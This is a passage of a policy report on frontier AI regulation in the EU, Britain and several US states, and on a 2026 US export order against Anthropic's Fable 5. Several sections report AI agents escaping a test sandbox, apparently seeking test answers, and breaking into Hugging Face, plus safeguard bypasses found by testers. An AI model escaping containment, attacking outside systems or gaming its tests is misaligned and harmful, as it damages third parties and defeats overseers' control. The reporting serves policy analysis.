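The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on these rules and those for general-purpose models. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapped with other laws. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause, and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, later backed one for the high-risk rules. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed pausing the high-risk rules as part of a package of changes called the digital omnibus.

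The official reason for the changes was that the standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, also cites delays in setting up the national authorities and the system for assessing products, and states that together these problems had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The companies had a fair point, since a business can't easily prove that it meets a requirement nobody has finished defining.

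More than 100 civil-society groups, including the network European Digital Rights, opposed the package, which also loosened privacy law. They called it a historic rollback of digital rights. They argued that the people who most need the high-risk rules, those whom software rejects for a job or a benefit, would have to wait longer for protection. Industry was partly responsible for the late standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that 55 per cent of the members of the main committee writing them worked for companies or consultancies.

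The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, with a final deadline. The Parliament and the member governments chose fixed dates instead:

| Duty | Original start | Start after the omnibus | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | Yes, though models already on sale by then have until August 2027 |
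| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale | Yes |
| Ban on AI for making sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
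| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

The delay will have effects after 2027, because the rules will exempt high-risk systems already on sale when they begin, unless a system's design later changes significantly. A company now has 16 more months to put a hiring tool on the market and keep it outside the rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

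But the omnibus also made the regime stricter in places. Besides the new bans, it gave the AI Office more power over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials may enter the company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. They can do this only inside the EU, but most of the leading models come from laboratories in California.

The delayed part of the Act depended on detailed standards and 27 national governments. The rules for the most capable models, which involved a few companies and one enforcer, started on time even though the Code came out more than two months late. This suggests that a narrow regime for frontier models would be easier to set up than a general one for AI.

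### The first test

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative before then.

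By then it had incidents to investigate. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

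Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) says in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that officials found the documents insufficient and then sent formal requests. This is modest evidence that legal powers add something to voluntary cooperation, though the replies have not been published.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal case. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that cases against both companies could begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

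The companies may have a good defence, because the Act doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on sale, and both incidents happened during tests. Several lawyers told the press in October that the Act therefore doesn't apply to them. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, Europe's regime has the same gap as an FDA for AI that only approves products for sale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists "loss of control" among the dangers the Act addresses, so it would be awkward if the Act didn't apply to the clearest example so far.

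### What compliance costs

The cost of the high-risk rules can only be forecast, since nobody has had to follow them yet. A 2021 study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated how many hours each duty would take and multiplied them by typical wages. It put the cost at about €29,000 a year for an AI product worth €170,000, or 17 per cent of the product's value. A company with no quality management system would pay roughly €193,000 to €330,000 more to set one up.

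The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, used these figures to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. Researchers at CEPS replied that the Center had misused their work. The 17 per cent figure applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements, and only to high-risk products, which they expected to make up between 5 and 15 per cent of the total.

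That share may be too low. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 business uses and found 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent to be low-risk. It could not tell which group the other 40 per cent belonged to. The average cost across all AI products, using the CEPS figure, depends heavily on the answer:

| Share of products that are high-risk | Average cost across all products |
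|---|---|
| 10% (middle of the CEPS range) | 1.7% |
| 18% (clear cases in the appliedAI study) | 3.1% |
| 58% (clear and unclear cases) | 9.9% |

All three are upper estimates, because most companies already keep some records and test their products. But companies in the unclear cases also have to pay lawyers to find out whether the rules apply to them.

None of these studies covers the duties for frontier models, which legislators added later. If a developer employed 50 people to meet those duties, at €300,000 each a year, it would spend €15 million a year, which is little for a company spending billions on computing power. Any delay to a release would cost more, but nobody has published a good measurement of that cost.

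### Do strict rules drive companies away?

Companies can respond to strict rules by moving their laboratories or by keeping their products out of the market. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later signed the Code.

Companies have delayed products in Europe, which has hurt users there, but these delays are poor evidence about the AI Act. Google's chatbot Bard arrived in July 2023, four months after its American launch, because of questions about privacy. In 2024 Apple postponed its AI features for European iPhones until the following spring, blaming an EU competition law. Meta, whose main dispute was over using Europeans' posts as training data, said that year it would withhold its models that handle images. The Act's duties for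 general-purpose models had not yet started when the companies made these decisions.

OpenAI's video generator Sora is another example. When it launched in December 2024, it was unavailable in Britain, which has no AI Act, as well as in the EU. OpenAI released it in both less than three months later.

There is less evidence about companies moving. In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI startups, also by appliedAI, 16 per cent said they were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI because of the proposed law. Their answers did not commit them to doing either, and startups that disliked the law may have been more likely to respond. No good study has counted how many left, or separated the Act's effect from that of the greater supply of money in America.

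### Has the Act made developers safer?

Nobody has shown that the Code has changed what developers do. Most leading developers now publish a framework for managing severe risks, but many had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the Code. When Lily Stelling and colleagues compared a draft of the Code with companies' public documents in 2025, they found that at least five companies had already described practices relevant to most of its safety measures.

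So the Code largely consisted of practices that the more careful companies said they already followed. It could still be useful, because a company under pressure can drop a voluntary promise more easily than a legal duty, and because careless competitors have to catch up. But outsiders would find the effect hard to see, because the safety reports go to the AI Office, most of them stay confidential, and American state laws began to require some of the same things in 2026.

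### Britain leaves it to existing regulators

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government set out five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to challenge decisions. It asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields, without any new law. A year later it gave those regulators £10 million in total to build up their expertise.

Britain's approach has worked where a regulator already had suitable powers. In January 2026, after Musk's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X under an online safety law. Ofcom did not have to wait for an AI statute, while the EU's ban on systems that make such images came into force only that December. But Ofcom acknowledged that the law did not cover every chatbot. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which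 studies the effects of AI on society, had warned in 2023 that no regulator had full responsibility for large parts of the economy, including recruitment. No British regulator is responsible for checking that a developer can contain its models during tests.

In November 2023, the government created a separate body, the AI Safety Institute, to test the most capable models and study their risks. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The government said from the start that the institute was not a regulator. The institute can't make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

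Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. That July the King's Speech, which lists the government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim but named no bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill the next year would make the companies' voluntary promises binding and give the institute more independence. No bill appeared in 2025. Ministers reportedly wanted to stay close to the Trump administration, and a fight over AI and copyright had made it harder to legislate on AI. As of December 2026, Britain still had no frontier AI law.

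Some members of Parliament want to legislate sooner. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced a bill to create an AI Authority, which would look for gaps in what the existing regulators cover. The House of Lords passed the first version in May 2024, but it lapsed when the election was called. In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians called for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

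### Is Britain too small to regulate alone?

Britain has about 69 million people, against 450 million in the EU. Suppose a developer earns a profit of €2 a year per inhabitant, or €900 million in the EU and €138 million in Britain. If following each set of rules costs it €200 million a year, it will stay in the EU and leave Britain.

Britain could reduce this risk by accepting the report that a developer already writes for the AI Office, because most of the cost of assessing a frontier model doesn't depend on how many countries use the results. By the same calculation, British rules might then add only €10 million to the developer's costs, and leaving the British market would make no sense. The argument from market size therefore applies mainly to British rules that differ from Europe's. Copying Europe's rules would be politically difficult, though, since many supporters of leaving the EU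 wanted Britain to write its own.

A case from Italy, which has fewer people than Britain, also suggests that companies don't leave so easily. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. However, these changes were cheap, and because Italy was enforcing an EU-wide law, OpenAI had reason to fear that other countries would follow.

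Britain has more to lose if research moves abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British regulator would have an important laboratory to inspect, but Google could credibly threaten to expand elsewhere.

### Would a regulator lose the companies' trust?

Britain's strongest reason for caution may be the institute itself. It has more than 100 technical staff, some from the leading developers, and few governments have anything comparable. Existing regulators would struggle to hire such people on their own budgets. This is a reason to keep the expertise in one place, and supporters of a dedicated regime can cite it as easily as opponents can.

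The institute's access to models depends on developers' goodwill. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had not let it test their models before release, despite promises at a summit the previous November. By the end of 2024, the institute had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In December 2025 it said it had evaluated more than 30 models and found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. For two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. Developers had clearly improved their safeguards, though nobody knows how much the institute contributed.

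If the institute could also fine companies, they might show it only what the law required and send lawyers to the meetings. American pilots in the 1970s were similarly reluctant to report their own mistakes to the FAA, which could take away their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976 and removes the names.

That precedent supports separating the two jobs. The institute could keep testing models and advising developers, while another body enforced a short list of duties, including a duty to give the institute access. Companies would still worry about what the institute passed on, and the law would have to specify when it must share a dangerous finding. But under the present arrangement, a developer with something to hide can decline the test, and the institute cannot compel it to take part.

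## California, New York and Illinois: from a vetoed bill to reporting laws

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed weaker laws, which mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

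### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It would have applied to any developer doing business in California, even if based elsewhere. Few could have afforded to give up the California market, since the state produces 14.5 per cent of American GDP, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank.

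The bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from weapons, cyberattacks or crimes the model committed by itself. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and from 2026 an independent auditor would have checked their compliance every year.

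No official had to approve a model. The attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation that caused harm was up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, so a developer that spent $100 million on that computing power could face a penalty of up to $10 million.

The bill had binding duties and penalties but a weak enforcing body. In August, Wiener had removed a proposed Frontier Model Division to satisfy the industry, leaving a nine-member board and an existing state agency to issue guidance.

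### Objections to a regime and objections to the bill

Supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research led to modern AI, and Elon Musk. They argued that the bill asked for little more than the leading companies had already voluntarily promised. Developers would choose their own precautions, and most startups would never spend enough to be covered. They also pointed out that victims could already sue a company that carelessly caused a disaster.

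Some opponents didn't want governments to regulate models at all. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, instead wanted rules against particular harmful uses, such as deepfake pornography. OpenAI said that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models, which is an objection to a state regime but not to a federal one.

Most of the other complaints were about the drafting. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, worried that developers would stop sharing their models openly if they were responsible for what other people did with them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics also warned that the compute threshold could become obsolete. Better drafting could fix both problems, for example by limiting responsibility for modified models and letting officials update the threshold.

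Other objections are harder to resolve. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025), the law professor Peter Salib noted that several commentators accepted the need for narrow rules against AI catastrophes but opposed every bill that contained them. They complained that terms such as "unreasonable" were vague, that state enforcers had too little money and that compliance would cost small firms relatively more. Salib replied that almost any law has these faults. He argued that critics who want a better law should be able to describe it and have some reason to expect legislators to pass it.

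This is a fair test, though someone could also use it to defend a bad bill whenever nothing better is available. It works best for SB 1047's general duty of care. A precise list of precautions would have been clearer, but nobody knew in 2024 which precautions it should include.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in a risky setting. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his warning that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

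That objection is hard to reconcile with his signing SB 53 a year later, because SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bigger difference between the two bills is that SB 53 has no general duty to prevent disasters. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

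### What passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, led by Li and two others, to suggest principles for a new law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took no position on any bill. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to follow its recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

New York's governor, like California's, refused to accept a safety standard that legislators had voted for. In June 2025 the legislature passed the RAISE Act, which banned developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, but only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the rest closer to California's law.

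Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The three laws compare as follows:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with revenue over $500 million | The same | Large frontier developers |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same, but the framework must describe safety measures "in detail" | A safety framework |
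| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Required |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version its legislature first passed. Fines of this size may be enough to make a company publish a document, which costs little to write, but they are less likely to make it delay a profitable release or pay for an expensive precaution.

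The published framework has some legal force because California can fine a developer for failing to follow it. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). Outsiders could hardly have made this accusation if OpenAI's safety commitments had been private. But each developer writes its own framework, and a vague one is hard to violate. New York requires detailed frameworks partly for this reason.

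New York has also done the most to create an enforcement body. It has set up an office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, that will receive incident reports and publish a yearly report on AI safety. The office is the closest thing the United States has to a dedicated AI regulator, although it has no safety standard to enforce. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, and the attorney general brings any lawsuits.

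Illinois goes beyond disclosure by requiring an annual independent audit of a developer's safety practices, as Edinger (2026) describes in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) overstates this requirement when it reports that the law forces companies "to prove their systems are safe" before the public can use them. Developers often release several models in a year, so some will reach the public between audits.

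### The argument for starting with transparency

Supporters of these laws argue that governments know too little to write good safety rules, and that disclosure is the quickest way to learn. They don't usually claim that publishing a plan makes a model safe.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call the problem an "evidence dilemma", much like the Collingridge dilemma. SB 53 is meant to resolve it. Companies design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. The state checks what it can, and legislators use the results to decide which precautions to make compulsory.

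This argument has support across the political spectrum. Brookings describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules without freezing the technology. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

It also persuaded some people who had opposed SB 1047. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later became the lead writer of President Trump's AI Action Plan, was one of that bill's best-known critics, but he backed SB 53. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in September 2025, he said that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that an early rule shapes what follows, even if it addresses the wrong problem. His example was rules that hold back openly shared models, when those models might turn out to be the best protection against a few enormously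 powerful AI companies. He also thought that thresholds based on computing power would become outdated, and preferred regulating companies instead.

SB 53 was lighter than the earlier bill, and by the time Ball supported it, he had also been impressed by the abilities of "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before answering. It is therefore hard to tell how far each of these changed his mind. Ball has since joined OpenAI.

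OpenAI changed its position more sharply. It had opposed SB 53, but after its agents escaped in July 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The weakness in the transparency argument is that nobody has to act on the reports. If they reveal a serious danger, a legislature still has to pass another law, probably against the same lobbying that weakened the first one. The reports must also cover the right events. Ziosi and colleagues, who support the approach, say California still needs to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. A case only about six months after SB 53 took effect showed why this is needed.

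### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how good some of its models were at hacking. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from attacking computer systems and put them in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. Agents running on the models got out, apparently reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to their test, and broke into its systems.

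The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the state's lawsuit. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible.

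SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. KQED explains that the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Even without an injury, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI's test wasn't of that kind, because a hacking test isn't designed to provoke an escape.

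The duty apparently didn't apply to OpenAI, so the company neither met nor broke it. Its public statement was voluntary. Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. But by September he was calling its failure to cover the break-in a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

SB 1047 might well have covered it, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt.

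### What a better reporting law could have done

A wider reporting duty would not have stopped the agents, because a company can't report an incident that its own monitoring has missed. Under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

A wider duty to report could have helped before July if agents had escaped earlier. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the testing environment. If even a few of these incidents had been reported to a public body with technical staff, it could have warned OpenAI and other developers that their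 sandboxes were failing to contain agents. Pilots' reports of near misses serve the same purpose in aviation.

But a warning would only have been advice. To prevent the break-in, someone would have needed the power to set a containment standard and forbid the test until the sandbox met it. None of the three state laws grants that power. The Illinois audits might reveal that a developer's sandbox was weak, but the first is not due until 2028.

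On the first day of the legislative session in December 2026, California lawmakers introduced several AI bills, including proposals for independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The case relies on two much older and more general laws instead of SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the law of public nuisance covers activities that endanger the public.

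Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived people by assuring them it tested its models under strict control when it knew its safeguards were inadequate. He also alleges that OpenAI created a nuisance, because testing dangerous models in a flawed environment puts at risk anyone whose computers are connected to the internet. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

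Opponents of a regime can cite the suit as evidence that existing law is enough. A state found out what had happened, identified the company responsible and went to court within four months, without needing an AI statute. The threat of similar suits will probably make other developers check their sandboxes.

The case also shows how uncertain enforcement is under existing law. The attorney general had to subpoena information, and he complains that OpenAI sent mostly public documents and redacted messages. A regulator with inspectors could have sent them to the company. It is uncertain whether a judge will treat careless AI testing as a public nuisance. California courts upheld a nuisance claim against makers of lead paint, but in 2021 a judge in the state rejected one against opioid manufacturers. If Bonta wins, a judge with no particular knowledge of AI may have to decide how OpenAI should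 contain its models, and the order will bind only OpenAI.

This incident was also unusually easy to take to court because the damage was limited, the victim noticed, and a company that can afford to pay admitted that its agents were responsible. The economic case for a regulatory regime concerns disasters in which some of those conditions are missing.

Disclosure and liability strengthen each other in one respect. A deception claim needs a public statement to compare with the facts, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish many. Lawyers therefore have more statements on which to base claims, but companies also have a reason to promise as little as they can.

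### Should Congress override the states?

While the states were passing these laws, Republicans in Washington were trying to block them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn with a clause in the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left the clause out.

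On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Under the order, states whose laws the administration considered onerous could also lose some broadband funding. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the three frontier laws remain valid unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

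The main argument for overriding state AI laws is that fifty states could pass conflicting rules. A developer can't easily build a different model for each state, so the strictest state's rules may in practice apply everywhere. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer object that legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York are imposing their will on the rest of the country. People in Texas or Ohio can't vote those legislators out, even though they may face higher prices or delayed products because of the rules.

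Salib argued in June 2025 that the worry about a patchwork of state laws was premature. One state's law isn't a patchwork, and other states could copy it more easily than write their own. If bad or conflicting laws did spread, Congress could still override them.

Frontier safety laws have so far developed much as he expected. New York rewrote its act to resemble California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on safety frameworks in these laws and in similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. All three laws let developers satisfy some duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The laws still differ, but a company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will also meet California's ordinary 15-day deadline.

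The complaint is stronger against state AI laws as a whole, which cover subjects from hiring to chatbots. A small company that sells software nationally may struggle to follow them all. Congress could address that problem without changing the frontier laws, which apply to a few very large companies.

The patchwork argument also supports a single federal law, but the ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 did not include one. Salib warned that if it passed, there would be no American law designed to prevent AI catastrophes, and that the Trump administration was unlikely to support a new one. Developers would still have faced lawsuits under general laws, which the moratorium mostly left alone, so Bonta could probably have brought much the same case. But they would not have had to publish safety plans, report incidents or submit to audits.

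If a federal law replaced the state laws with its own duties, the question would instead be whether its protections were better than the ones it removed. By late 2026, the leading draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, offered a federal framework in exchange for a three-year override of state laws on AI model development.

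## Claude Fable 5: a model withdrawn by a government that had no AI regulator

In June 2026, while Congress argued about overriding the states, the Trump administration forced one of the world's most capable AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, off the market for 18 days. The administration had no AI regulator or AI safety law to rely on, so it used its powers over exports.

### A voluntary order

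In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, which defenders can patch and attackers can use to break in. Anthropic argued that the model was too dangerous to release broadly (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026) and gave it only to selected users.

The White House drafted an executive order on such models, which President Trump was due to sign on 21 May. He postponed the signing, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and signed a weaker version on 2 June.

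The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires security agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

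Agencies had 60 days to set this up. The dispute over Fable began after ten.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. The teiss report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had also approved the release.

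At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in America and its foreign employees. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

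The letter mentioned a risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models but, Anthropic said, gave no details. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave more of the government's account, which Rozenshtein (2026) describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, which Sacks considered a grave problem. Officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Sacks said they turned to export controls only after the company refused.

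Anthropic said the bypass had only led Fable to find some minor flaws that other models could also find. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the most serious result, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. Those models included its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and the government published no evidence to the contrary. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department forced the model offline either without waiting for its own experts' findings or despite those findings.

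The company got some of the blame. Kahn quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who thought a firm that kept describing its product as a weapon shouldn't be surprised when a government believed it.

### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia. The department had often sent such letters about computer chips, but never about access to an AI model, and the law firm found no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule against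 every foreigner.

More basically, it is also unclear whether someone who types a question into a model has received an export at all. The department had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of software generally isn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests the law didn't already cover it.

The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it a vast number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. It notes that when a company shares software with a foreigner inside the United States, export rules exempt the version that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it.

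Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was more plausible. The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include some of a model's answers, such as those that help with a cyberattack. But that would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, and whether they worked was the point in dispute. One customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

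Officials who see a danger that no law was written for will look for a law written for something else, as the FDA did with a poisonous elixir in 1937. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* makes a similar point about Fable, arguing that unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI, private one-off orders may be all it has. The danger was clearer in 1937, because the elixir was definitely killing people.

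### How Fable came back

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent the department 12 questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked what evidence it had, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

The department never published any criteria. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

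- look for security risks and deal with them;
- work with the government on procedures for releasing these models and future ones;
- report malicious activity to the government.

The department reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the department's letter gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal if it did so.

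Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts more programming work that is harmless.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, so on 26 June the company released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Sam Altman said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The request is some evidence against the theory that the administration was simply punishing Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon in February over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. That evidence is limited, because the government gave Anthropic an order rather than a request.

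Whether withdrawing Fable was worthwhile depends on who was right about the bypass. In the earlier example of an AI approval regime, a new model was worth $100 million a day to its users and a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm. On those figures, 18 days without Fable cost its users $1.8 billion, so the order had to cut the chance of disaster by more than 0.18 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is possible if Sacks was right, but very unlikely if Anthropic was, because attackers could have used the other models instead. The order also took a tool away from defenders, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it weakened the cyber capabilities of America's allies.

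### Licensing in disguise

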